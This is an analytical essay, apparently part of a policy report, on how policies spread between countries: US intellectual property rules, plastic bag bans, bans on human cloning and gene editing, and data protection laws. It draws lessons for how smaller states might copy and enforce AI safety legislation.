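Data exclusivity is one of many intellectual property rules that the United States has promoted abroad. Morin and Gold (2014), in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, studied a wider set of these rules in 121 developing countries from 1995 to 2008. They scored each country from 0 to 9 on how far it had adopted American rules that went beyond the World Trade Organization's minimum, and compared each country with itself over time. The table shows the estimated change in a country's score.

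| Change in a country's situation | 1995–1999 | 2000–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| On the US Priority Watch List the year before | +0.38 | +0.19, not significant |
| US trade preferences under review the year before | +0.28 | −0.62 |
| Trade agreement with the US in force | no estimate | +1.77 |
| Ten more US-backed training events | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Highest score elsewhere in the region rises by 1 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

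The United States puts countries on its Priority Watch List when it accuses them of protecting intellectual property poorly, and listed countries risk trade sanctions. In the late 1990s, listed countries tended to adopt more American rules. After 2000 this effect was no longer clear, and countries whose trade preferences were under review moved away from American rules. Morin and Gold link the change partly to a 1999 World Trade Organization ruling that limited unilateral sanctions. Trade agreements then became the main route by which American rules spread, supported by training, education in the United States and competition between neighbours.

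The order of events is less certain than this account suggests. The data begin in 1995, so the claim that coercion started the process depends on earlier studies of American pressure in the 1980s and early 1990s. The first period also has no estimate for trade agreements, so the table can't show that their influence grew. Countries on the watch list or with a US trade agreement received more training, so training was not independent of pressure.

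Morin and Gold also define coercion more narrowly than Michael does. They treat a trade agreement as a bargain if a country gains something beyond relief from a threat, such as better access to the American market, whereas Michael counts the threat to withhold such benefits as coercion. If coercion includes rewards as well as penalties, as it usually does in diffusion research, much of what Morin and Gold describe as a move away from coercion was a move from penalties to rewards.

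The evidence on competition is mixed. Michael's dissertation, *"To Promote the Progress"?*, covers three kinds of intellectual property law and finds little sign that countries adopted them to gain a competitive advantage. Morin and Gold's regional measure suggests that they did, but it could also reflect American pressure on a whole region at once. Morin and Gold also give some more direct examples, such as the Dominican Republic, which strengthened its intellectual property law while trying to join Central America's trade talks with the United States, because it wanted the same market access as its neighbours.

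Their index covers laws on the books and not enforcement. A country could score highly without ever prosecuting anyone.

### Signs that distinguish learning from coercion

Researchers learn most from a law's timing when they compare it with the start of negotiations. Latin American officials took up private pensions before the World Bank began to promote them, which suggests learning. Data exclusivity usually arrived during EU accession talks or around a US trade agreement, which suggests coercion. The date of the final treaty can mislead because countries may change their laws well before or after it. EU applicants changed their laws years before they joined, while Peru signed its agreement with the United States in 2006 and, as Palmedo notes, implemented the intellectual property provisions in 2009. The same comparison would help researchers interpret a data protection law passed while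 a country seeks an EU adequacy decision, which allows personal data to flow freely from the EU to that country, or an AI bill dropped during trade talks with Washington.

Drafts can show where a law came from. Weyland found that an early version of Bolivia's pension plan had a two-page bibliography listing twelve reports by Chilean consultants. But foreign drafters are common whether a country copies a law by choice or under pressure. According to an Oxfam study cited by Morin and Gold, Guatemala's congress strengthened its intellectual property law with the help of US-funded legal advice. It is more useful to know whether the drafters, or whoever paid them, could punish a refusal. The Chilean consultants could not, although some of their funders could.

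Governments that have learned from a policy usually cite its results. Pension reformers pointed to Chile's returns, savings and growth, even if they misread them. Governments negotiating over trial data instead argued against the rule and asked for more time. Public statements made after adoption are weaker evidence, since a government that gave in to pressure has reason to claim it was persuaded. Officials' private statements before the decision are more reliable, but in the trial-data case many are available only because someone leaked the cables.

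## Plastic bag bans

Many poorer countries banned plastic bags before rich ones did, and no lender or trading partner made them do it. Bhutan banned them in 1999 and Bangladesh in 2002, and Rwanda barred them from its shops in 2004. San Francisco became the first American city with a ban in 2007. Bag bans are therefore a good place to look for states copying their peers without pressure from a great power.

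### Bans in the South, charges in the North

*Developing Countries in the Lead* (Knoblauch, Mederake and Stein, 2018) compared how bag policies spread in richer and poorer countries. The table below counts entries in the paper's dated list of policies. It counts each national government once per column, from its first ban or first tax, and leaves out measures covering only part of a country. The Global South here means countries eligible for official development aid.

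| By the end of | Bans, Global South | Of these, in Africa | Bans, Global North | Taxes, Global North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2007 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2012 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 2017 | 34 | 20 | 3 | 11 |

The list shows the order of events better than the totals. *Legal Limits on Single-Use Plastics and Microplastics*, a review by Excell, Salcedo-La Viña and colleagues for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), found more laws. By July 2018, 127 of 192 countries regulated plastic bags in some way. Ninety-one of them, 34 in Africa, banned or restricted making, importing or handing out the bags, and 30 countries charged consumers a fee. The African total includes Mali, Togo and Zimbabwe, which are missing from the list. Very few of these bans were total, and most exempted thicker bags, biodegradable ones or certain uses.

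A later count by the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024) found that 141 countries had banned or restricted at least one plastic product. The count includes products such as straws and cutlery as well as bags, so it can't show how many bag bans have followed since 2018.

Europe's late surge had a different cause from Africa's. Unlike African governments, EU members had to reduce their use of lightweight bags under a 2015 EU directive, and eight of them introduced bag taxes in 2018 alone.

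### Local causes

The early bans had local causes, according to a 2009 article by Jennifer Clapp and Linda Swanston based largely on press reports, official documents and earlier research. Bangladesh's campaign gained force in 1998, when people blamed plastic bags for blocking drains and keeping floodwater in place for two months. Indian states worried about landslides and about sacred cows that starved after eating bags. Taiwan was concerned about toxic fumes from incinerators, and South Africa was concerned partly about litter that put off tourists.

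Clapp and Swanston concluded that the norm against plastic bags had moved from the global South to the North, the reverse of the usual direction for environmental rules. They described the early bans as simultaneous and bottom-up rather than as governments copying each other, and no treaty or organised international campaign connected the early adopters. Their account is close to the null hypothesis that governments decided independently. Many governments faced the same problem at about the same time, because shops in developing countries began routinely handing out plastic bags in the 1990s and few towns there collected rubbish reliably.

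Knoblauch and colleagues also attribute the southern bans mainly to domestic problems, and northern policies more to worldwide public pressure. They found that adoptions followed a diffusion curve, but this doesn't prove copying. They designed their study to develop hypotheses, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Uji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Postmaterialism and Environmental Protection Revisited*, tested one domestic cause, imported plastic waste, by modeling when countries adopted bag regulations, using data on 133 countries from 1992 to 2019. Countries that imported plastic waste tended to regulate bags earlier, while exporting it made no clear difference. The proposed explanation is that processing foreign waste causes visible local pollution, which angers residents and makes bags an obvious target.

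### Signs of copying

The details of the laws are better evidence of copying than their dates. In 2007 Kenya combined a ban on bags thinner than 30 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) with a 120% excise duty. *The comparative political economy of plastic bag bans in East Africa* (Behuria, 2019) reports that Uganda's finance minister proposed the same limit and rate in her 2009 budget speech. Two finance ministries are unlikely to have chosen both figures independently. Uganda may have copied Kenya, or both may have followed the same advice. Nairobi-based UNEP had recommended in 2005 that Kenya ban thin bags and tax thicker ones, and it hoped other countries would use the same model.

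Other matches are weaker evidence of copying. South Africa and Botswana both set their threshold at 24 microns, an unusual number that they seem unlikely to have chosen independently. Six African states chose 30 microns, but so did Albania, Cambodia and Nepal, which suggests that 30 may just be a convenient round number.

Ireland introduced its bag tax in 2002 and cut bag use by more than 90%, so it was the obvious policy to copy if governments were learning from results. Yet the only African countries in the Knoblauch list that relied on a tax alone were South Africa, Botswana and Mozambique. This is some evidence against learning, but it is not decisive. A tax depends on shops that collect it and pass it on, so a government whose citizens buy from street traders could have studied Ireland carefully and still preferred a ban. Large-scale evidence on litter came much later. Earth911's *The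 State of Plastic Bans in the United States* calls a study published in June 2025 the most rigorous. That study used data from 45,067 shoreline cleanups.

Reputation seems to have mattered more, at least in Rwanda. Behuria found no sign of pressure from local groups outside the government. Officials wanted Rwanda to be a "first mover in the region in environmental action", and they were trying to attract tourists and investors to a clean, modern capital modelled on Singapore. Similarly, *The Bag Ban Theory*, a 2025 report from the Jamaican think tank CAPRI, lists regional leadership in sustainability among the aims of the bans in Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados and Jamaica.

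Rwanda also pressed its neighbours to follow, through the East African Community (EAC), a regional bloc. It joined the EAC only in 2007, so its lobbying there cannot explain Tanzania's 2006 ban, the first of those listed in an EU case study that calls Rwanda a catalyst, published on Capacity4dev, the European Commission's development website. The lobbying probably had more effect on how governments handled bans they had already announced. A Ugandan trade official told Behuria that Rwanda's "persistent talk of plastic bags at EAC meetings" made the subject difficult to ignore. In later work Behuria attributes Kenya's eventual enforcement partly to a perceived need to compete with Rwanda for regional environmental leadership. Kenya was emulating Rwanda in seeking that standing, and was also competing with it for tourism and service businesses.

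The evidence that states copied each other's plastic bag bans is fairly good for East Africa from about 2005 and thin elsewhere. Even in East Africa, UNEP's encouragement may explain some of the bans, although UNEP could not punish governments that ignored it.

### Why the rule was easy to copy

A basic bag ban needs little more than a definition, a thickness limit and a penalty. A customs officer can check the thickness with a simple gauge, and police and market inspectors can handle the rest of the enforcement. Rules on what bags are made of are harder to administer, because an inspector can't confirm the material by looking. Forty-one countries have such rules, mostly to favour biodegradable material.

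People could also see the harm without an expert to explain it, because bags turned up in blocked drains and in the stomachs of dead cows.

In several of the countries that banned plastic bags early, few companies had much to lose. Clapp and Swanston reported that Bangladesh's bag makers employed 18,000 people and had eight trade associations that failed to agree on a common position. The older jute industry, which included state-owned mills, stood to gain from a ban because it made the main alternative. Rwanda had almost no plastics industry. One factory owner there had just borrowed money to restart his family's plant when the government announced its plans, and he told Behuria that he "almost packed up and left".

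Bans were easier to adopt where the plastics industry was weak, but this doesn't explain enforcement. Kenya's manufacturers were stronger and better organised than Uganda's, yet Kenya enforced a ban first. Behuria attributes Kenya's earlier enforcement to its campaigners, including Nobel laureate Wangari Maathai, and to UNEP's presence in Nairobi. Uganda's government had less interest in presenting Kampala as a regional hub.

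### Lobbying and open borders

Industry groups fought bag rules with some of the tactics that tobacco companies had used against smoking rules. San Francisco originally wanted to charge for bags. According to Clapp and Swanston, bag manufacturers spent $1 million lobbying California's legislature, which then prohibited such charges, so the city passed a ban instead. After Oakland passed its own ban, an industry coalition sued. Some American states later used preemption more broadly, barring local bag bans altogether.

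Kenya's government announced plastic bag bans in 2005, 2007 and 2011, but manufacturers helped to keep them from taking effect. The country's environment agency sided with the manufacturers, warning that more than 4,000 people would lose their jobs. Kenya's plastic production grew by a third between 2010 and 2014, to 400,000 tonnes a year.

In June 2018 Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, ordered 45 manufacturers to stop producing plastics. By October the trade minister wanted a gradual phase-out, and in November Museveni said he opposed a ban and favoured recycling. Uganda had announced four bans and implemented none of them, according to Behuria's 2021 article *Ban the (plastic) bag?*.

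Lax neighbours undermined the stricter states. Rwanda's ban created a market for smugglers, because factories in nearby countries went on making bags. In Uganda, manufacturers argued against taking action, saying that foreign bags would come in regardless of the law.

A common regional rule would have reduced both problems. A Rwandan legislator proposed one in 2011 and the EAC's parliament passed it, but Kenya refused to assent. The EastAfrican's *Africa urged to emulate Rwanda's ban on polythene bags* reported that Kenya wanted a levy rather than Rwanda's blanket ban. The parliament again passed a bill in 2017. SMEP Programme's *Insights from Trade in Plastics & Non-Plastic Substitutes in the Region* (2026) still described the eight member states' rules as fragmented, and gave 2026 as the target for passing a new regional bill.

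### Strict and nominal enforcement

Rwanda enforced its ban early. Smugglers faced up to six months in jail, and company executives faced up to a year for using plastic packaging without permission. Inspectors made surprise visits to shops and factories. But smuggling remained common. In 2017 the local paper bag maker with the largest market share was running its factory at 25–30% of capacity, which its owner blamed on cheap smuggled plastic and imported paper bags.

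Kenya did not seriously enforce a plastic bag ban until 2017, twelve years after its first one. Under the 2017 ban, anyone who made, sold or carried a plastic bag faced up to four years in prison or a fine of $40,000. Local manufacturers stopped production, apart from a few with special permission to supply the food industry, and the authorities shut down a Nairobi market for widespread violations. Manufacturers said they had dismissed 60–90% of their workers, though they had an obvious reason to overstate the figure. Behuria reports arrests and raids but gives no totals, so it is hard to say how likely offenders were to be caught.

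Trade data suggest that Kenya's wider plastics problem continued. The country imported $40 million of single-use plastics in 2022, according to the SMEP Programme. That figure covers more than carrier bags, so it doesn't show that the bag ban failed.

Many of the early bans needed a second attempt. Of the thirteen Global South countries that had a ban by 2012, *Developing Countries in the Lead* lists six as adopting another later. Some of these later laws widened the first, but the list attributes those in Bhutan and Kenya to the earlier bans being ineffective. Tanzania, a seventh country, followed its 2006 ban with another in 2019, which *Readiness and the political economy of plastic ban in Nigeria* credits with high compliance among producers and visibly less litter. Adoption dates therefore make the spread of effective bans look much faster than it was. Excell and colleagues did not assess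 enforcement, so the share of their 127 countries that had only symbolic laws is unknown.

### How a duty on AI developers would compare

Smaller states could copy some AI safety provisions, such as a compute threshold, from another country's law almost as easily as Uganda copied a 30-micron limit for plastic bags. Most smaller states have no frontier model developers, so they would face little opposition from local employers, much like Rwanda with its tiny plastics industry. A government that wants to look modern could also gain some prestige by acting before its neighbours.

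Voters would find harm from AI much harder to see than plastic bags clogging a drain. A government that passed an AI safety law for the sake of its reputation would therefore face less domestic pressure to enforce the law once it had been praised for the announcement.

AI safety rules would also be harder to enforce than bag bans. Kenyan police could raid shops and close a market because the bags and their sellers were in Kenya. A frontier developer may have no staff or computers in a smaller state, so the state might have to threaten to block a service that its own citizens and companies use. It may have no comparable substitute for a frontier model, whereas paper and cloth bags can replace plastic ones.

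An inspector can't directly measure how much computation went into training a model, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer's figures. It would also need specialists to judge whether a risk assessment was any good. A duty to publish a safety framework would be the closest equivalent to a bag ban, since any official can check whether a company has published a document.

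## Bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing

On 23 February 1997 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Twelve days later Argentina banned cloning experiments on human beings, by a presidential decree that appears in UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008). Nobody had cloned a human being, and no verified case has followed. Governments banned human cloning because of harm they expected, as they would with most AI safety provisions, whereas bag bans dealt with litter people could already see.

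The method behind Dolly replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. In reproductive cloning, doctors would place the resulting embryo in a womb and let it grow into a baby. In research cloning, which supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Nearly every government opposes reproductive cloning, but governments disagree about research cloning because some people hope it will provide tissue for transplants and others regard an embryo as a human life.

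### How fast the bans spread

*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed 30 countries, 23 of which had national laws banning or suspending reproductive cloning. Five of these laws predated the news about Dolly. Spain outlawed cloning in 1988, and Germany, Sweden, Austria and Iceland had laws that covered it, in some cases only by implication. The table counts countries by the dates of the laws in the survey, so Britain enters in 2001 with its explicit ban, and France in 2004 with a law that replaced an older one.

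| By | Countries with a ban or moratorium, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Dolly's announcement | 5 |
| End of 1997 | 8 |
| End of 1999 | 11 |
| End of 2001 | 12 |
| End of 2003 | 21 |
| December 2004 | 23 |

The 25 sampled countries without a ban in early 1997 adopted one at an average rate of about 12% a year. But Pattinson and Caulfield chose countries for which they could get reliable information, many of them rich, and the rest of the world adopted bans far more slowly. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* (2004) cited a UNESCO count of 29 countries with bans out of 191, eight of which had only implicit bans. If about five countries had bans before Dolly, the worldwide adoption rate up to June 2004 was roughly 2% a year.

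A United Nations University report in November 2007 counted more than 50 countries with bans on human reproductive cloning, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. That implies an adoption rate of about 4% a year after 2004. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* later put the number at "some five dozen". These counts used different rules, so some of the acceleration in adoption may come from more thorough searching.

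The laws in the 30 countries came in two bursts, with three in 1997 and nine in 2002 and 2003. Before the second burst, the Raelian sect and the Italian doctor Severino Antinori had announced plans to clone people, and the UN had begun talks on a treaty.

### The international texts

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding declaration on the human genome in November 1997. Under Article 11, reproductive cloning is contrary to human dignity and states should not permit it.

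The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its binding convention on biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. The Oviedo Convention forbids creating embryos for research and making changes to the genome that descendants would inherit. A 1998 protocol bans creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The Council later wrote a convention on AI.

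Neither text defines "human being". When the Netherlands signed the protocol, it declared that the term covered only people who had been born, which left research cloning outside the ban. Pattinson and Caulfield also point out that neither text provides any sanction for violations. Even so, governments were slow to ratify the cloning protocol, and only 23 of the Council's 47 members had done so by 2016 (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*).

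### Why the UN treaty failed

France and Germany asked the UN in August 2001 for a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. They expected the treaty to prompt national laws and so deprive would-be cloners of places to work. The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and the Vatican (a UN observer) wanted to ban research cloning too.

Each side preferred no treaty to the other side's version. Opponents of research cloning thought that a narrow ban would implicitly endorse it. Britain, Belgium, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea would not accept a treaty that outlawed work they allowed, and several of them had money at stake. Britain's biotechnology industry employed 19,000 people in 2001, although a British official denied that economic interests affected the country's position. Singapore was building a research complex for some 2,000 scientists.

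Delay also suited the governments that allowed research cloning. A Danish diplomat told the Center for Public Integrity that "time is on our side" because five more years would produce significant research.

Smaller states were prominent on every side. Costa Rica sponsored a draft total ban. Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years, and the UN's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79 in November 2003. Most of the organisation's members had no policy on cloning yet. According to the UN's record, Uganda, a member that had co-sponsored the total ban, spoke against the delay. Nigeria also objected, arguing that developing countries would have to supply the embryos for other people's research.

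The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but states still did not agree. In March 2005 it adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. In the declaration, the Assembly asked states to prohibit cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain voted against it because the wording could mean a total ban. South Africa abstained, saying the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue their research. Norway had banned both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus (United Nations, 2005).

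Countries with no cloning research had little to lose by voting for a total ban. Diplomats who supported research cloning complained that many of the governments demanding a total ban had no cloning law of their own.

UNESCO reached a similar deadlock a few years later. Langlois studied its bioethics committees, partly by attending their meetings. An expert working group recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning in 2008, only further dialogue in 2009, and a binding ban or moratorium in 2010. Government delegates feared another divisive negotiation. Germany and Brazil now preferred the status quo, and one expert asked why the two countries had thought a treaty timely in 2001 but premature in 2010. The expert committee decided by consensus, which gave each member a veto, and UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011.

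By 2015 the government delegates supported a ban, but nobody began drafting a treaty. Langlois blames much of the earlier failure on the format of the meetings. At one 2011 meeting, the public session on cloning lasted little more than an hour. Better meetings might have helped, but the UN had already spent four years on the subject and failed because of a conflict over research.

The deadlock mattered most to countries that wanted a model for their own laws. All three UNESCO working groups on the subject found that developing countries needed a basis for national legislation. Langlois suggests that UNESCO could meet this need without a treaty, by sharing existing laws and holding workshops.

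### Reacting to Dolly or copying each other

Much of the spread looks like a shared reaction to the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Legislators acted too quickly to have seen how other countries' bans worked. A member of the US House of Representatives introduced a cloning bill within days, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (Isasi, Knoppers and colleagues, 2004), which compares policies in Latin America, Asia and Africa, says that Dolly and the would-be cloners "galvanized the political will of individual countries" to ban reproductive cloning.

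The wording of the laws is also evidence against simple copying. Pattinson and Caulfield found no two countries with identical measures, even among countries that seemed alike. Some laws ban the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep, some ban any method of making identical people, and others regulate research on fertilised eggs without mentioning cloning.

International texts did influence some governments. The city of Buenos Aires passed a law in 2001 that made UNESCO's declaration its guide to rules on human genome research. Portugal had no cloning statute and relied on the Council of Europe's convention and protocol. Greece's government cited the protocol and a report by its national bioethics committee to explain why its 2002 law banned only reproductive cloning. Luxembourg had no law on fertility treatment, and practice there partly followed a 1994 French law, according to *The Evolution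 of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction*.

*Not Waiting for Congress to Act* (Sonfield, 2002) reports that five American states explicitly banned human cloning between 1997 and 2001. Michigan and Virginia permanently banned both reproductive and research cloning. California, Louisiana and Rhode Island banned only reproductive cloning, and their bans were all due to expire in 2003. President Clinton's bioethics commission had recommended in 1997 that any ban lapse after three to five years. The three states may have followed that advice, or Louisiana and Rhode Island may have copied California. Israel's 1999 moratorium also lasted five years, but that is a common length for a temporary law.

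The shocks probably explain most of the timing, while treaties and expert bodies influenced the content of some laws. These comparisons cannot show how much one country's ban raised another's chance of adopting one. None uses the kind of yearly adoption model that Shipan and Volden fitted to smoking rules.

### The 14-day limit

Embryo research rules show clearer signs of copying. Many countries that permit such research forbid scientists from growing an embryo beyond 14 days. A British inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended this limit in 1984, and Britain's Parliament enacted it in 1990. Australia's law, as amended in 2006, sets a penalty of ten years in prison for exceeding the same limit.

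The 14-day limit has a biological basis. At about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Other inquiries might have chosen the same point independently, and an American ethics board had proposed 14 days in 1979. But they could also have chosen implantation, about a week earlier, or the first signs of a nervous system, about a week later. The repeated choice of 14 days suggests that countries followed an accepted standard, and Britain's was the best known because it had become law.

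For decades the limit did not restrict research in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which publishes influential guidelines, stopped listing longer growth as prohibited. It recommended that countries discuss the question publicly and that regulators then consider projects individually.

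This revision did not change any national law. Legislatures that copied the number have to amend their own statutes and may do so at different times. France is preparing to update its bioethics law, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the update might mean for research on embryos and on embryo-like structures made from stem cells.

### Heritable gene editing

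Heritable gene editing alters an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child could pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had altered a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to the virus. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him (*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

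China's health ministry had forbidden heritable gene editing since 2003, but the penalties were weak. In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues surveyed 106 countries' rules on heritable gene editing in 2020. *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, the Center for Genetics and Society's summary of the survey, reports that 70 countries prohibited it outright and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions. Three had unclear policies, 28 had no relevant policy and none expressly permitted it. The Center campaigns for strict rules, and two of its staff co-wrote the survey, but the researchers published the legal texts behind their classifications.

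The survey counted guidelines, codes of conduct and ratified treaties, so some of the 75 countries with a prohibition may not have had a criminal law against the practice. Twenty-nine European countries had joined the Oviedo Convention, so one treaty could account for more than a third of the prohibitions, although many of its members also had their own laws. Elsewhere, the relevant rule could be part of a much broader law. For Benin, *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 code on children.

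Most of this spread happened before He's experiment. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, published in 2014, reported that 13 of 14 countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells already prohibited heritable modification. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that legislatures drafted most of the laws that now apply to gene editing before the technique existed. Older bans on altering the human germline happened to cover it. Copying in the two years after He's announcement can therefore explain little of the 2020 total.

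Governments have continued to tighten their rules. Japan outlawed reproductive cloning in 2000, and in July 2026 its parliament passed a law against implanting edited embryos in people or animals, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

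Global oversight has moved more slowly. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and proposed reviewing it three years later. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

Heritable editing now also has a commercial advocate, the New York startup Origin Genomics, which wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Reproductive cloning never had much business support, so heritable editing may be a better test of how well such bans survive once companies want them lifted.

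### Cloning as a precedent for AI

More than 50 countries had banned human cloning by 2007, although the United States had no federal ban. They legislated before any disaster and without being able to learn from other countries' results. Smaller states could likewise adopt AI safety provisions without waiting for the United States.

Countries banned human cloning without agreeing on why it was wrong. Pattinson and Caulfield observe that the same ban can satisfy people who think cloning always violates human dignity and people who only think it is unsafe for now. An AI safety provision could similarly attract both people worried about terrorism and people worried about losing control of AI systems.

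But reproductive cloning was unusually easy to give up, because few companies expected to profit from it and no rival powers were racing to achieve it. Research cloning did attract investment and national ambition, and countries disagreed about whether to allow it. Of the 30 countries Pattinson and Caulfield studied, 17 did not permit it and up to 13 might have allowed it. Frontier AI is much more like research cloning, because it also attracts investment and national ambition. A government that hopes to build an AI industry has a reason to oppose strict duties, as Britain and Singapore had a reason to oppose a total cloning ban.

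The prohibited act was also clear, because a doctor either places a cloned embryo in a womb or does not, whereas an AI model can become more dangerous by degrees. Even so, drafters of cloning laws struggled to keep up with the science. Finland defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation, which the Dolly technique bypasses, so its law may not have covered research cloning. Sonfield noted that some American state laws banned only the Dolly technique and might miss other methods. A compute threshold could similarly become outdated if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation.

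The 14-day limit on embryo research also suggests a political problem with AI thresholds. Governments could easily adopt a threshold that no existing model had reached, but developers would have much more reason to oppose it once their models approached it.

It is also doubtful that the bans prevented human cloning. In 2004 more than 150 countries had no law against it, including some with the necessary laboratories. The 2007 United Nations University report predicted that without a global prohibition, cloned people were "just a matter of time". States never agreed on a binding global ban, as *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* confirms, yet the prediction has not come true.

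The United States is the most useful comparison because it had both the scientists and the money. Some rules did apply there. Federal funds could not be used for human cloning, the Food and Drug Administration has claimed authority over it since 1998, and twelve states had passed cloning laws by about 2005, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. But a determined team could still have worked in a state without a ban. *A Rush to Caution* (Epstein 1998) had argued for "watchful waiting" over hasty legislation, and Congress did roughly that.

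Danger and lack of demand probably did more than the bans to prevent reproductive cloning. Animal cloning often failed, and trying it in people would have risked the health of mother and child. The bans may have helped by making the work disreputable and leaving fewer places to do it. He Jiankui went ahead with heritable gene editing despite China's prohibition, which suggests that a weakly enforced rule achieves little once a technique becomes workable.

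AI developers already have working products that people pay for, so an AI safety rule would have to do much more to restrain them than cloning bans had to do. Most countries that banned cloning had nobody attempting it, so the number of bans is weak evidence of how a rule would work against companies determined to continue.

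## Data protection laws

Data protection laws limit how companies and public bodies collect, use and pass on information about people. They affect nearly every business, whereas bans on human cloning cost hardly any company money, yet most countries now have a data protection law. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, and more than 130 countries had legislated by 2019. They did so without a lead from the United States, which still has no comprehensive federal law, or China, which did not pass its Personal Information Protection Law until 2021. Most of them drew on Europe's model, and Europe rewarded a few for following it closely.

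### Counting the laws

The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has kept the longest record of countries with data privacy laws. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, listed countries by the year of their first law and found that an average of 3.3 countries a year had adopted one since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. He counted 76 countries in 2011, 120 in 2017, 132 in 2019 and 172 by March 2025. The pace since 2020 is above the average since 1973 but below that of 2011 to 2019, when his count rose by 56, or seven a year. He has since added the Gambia, whose parliament passed a bill in September 2025, and Djibouti, bringing the total to 174.

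The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counted fewer countries, 144, at about the same time. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey) includes only comprehensive laws that had taken effect. Greenleaf counts a law once a country enacts it, and he includes laws that cover only private companies, as in Singapore, or only public bodies, as in Yemen. These partial laws explain little of the gap, because a map limited to comprehensive laws, which Greenleaf (2025) considers accurate, still shows 166. Most of the difference probably comes from laws that were not yet in force and from disagreement over what counts as comprehensive.

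The IAPP's newest count is higher than Greenleaf's. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, with eight more considering drafts. The world has fewer than 200 countries, so the 240 must include territories, and the rise from 144 to 179 can't be read as 35 new national laws. The IAPP's older figures don't show a reliable trend either. *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* gives 120 countries for 2017, the same as Greenleaf, but the two counts differed by almost thirty by early 2025.

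### The European models

The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on data protection, Convention 108, in 1981, and countries outside Europe may join it. Turkey ratified it in 2016, the same year it passed its own law, according to the think tank CEPA. But countries have been much quicker to pass national laws than to ratify treaties. By March 2025 an updated version, Convention 108+, had 33 ratifications and needed five more to take effect. In August 2025, Greenleaf noted that only 16 of the African Union's 55 members had still ratified its equivalent, the Malabo Convention.

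The EU's 1995 directive required member states to bring their laws to a common standard. It also restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave governments outside the EU a reason to care about the directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in May 2018. The GDPR applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

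EU officials were open about their ambitions for the GDPR. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical account by an American think tank, quotes Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, as saying "We want to set the global standard". But the GDPR cannot have started the spread of data protection laws, because about 70% of the countries in Greenleaf's 2025 count already had one by early 2017, more than a year before the GDPR took effect.

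The GDPR had more influence on the content of later laws. Thailand's law includes a right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service, and a duty to report data breaches. *The European model*, by the French privacy regulator CNIL, cites both as features of the GDPR. Governments also borrowed from the regulation before it was final. Japan's 2015 amendments included a concept of de-identified information similar to one in the European Commission's 2012 proposal.

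Schwartz (2019) argues in *Global Data Privacy* that European law was also easy to copy because one statute covers both companies and government. The EU chose this form to harmonise its members' rules, not to export it. American privacy law has separate rules for different industries and states, so a foreign drafter has no single text to start from.

*The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 web pages for two years from November 2017. It found that most American online services gave their European customers more protection than their American customers. The *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies spread the rules, was therefore limited even in the field people often cite as its best example.

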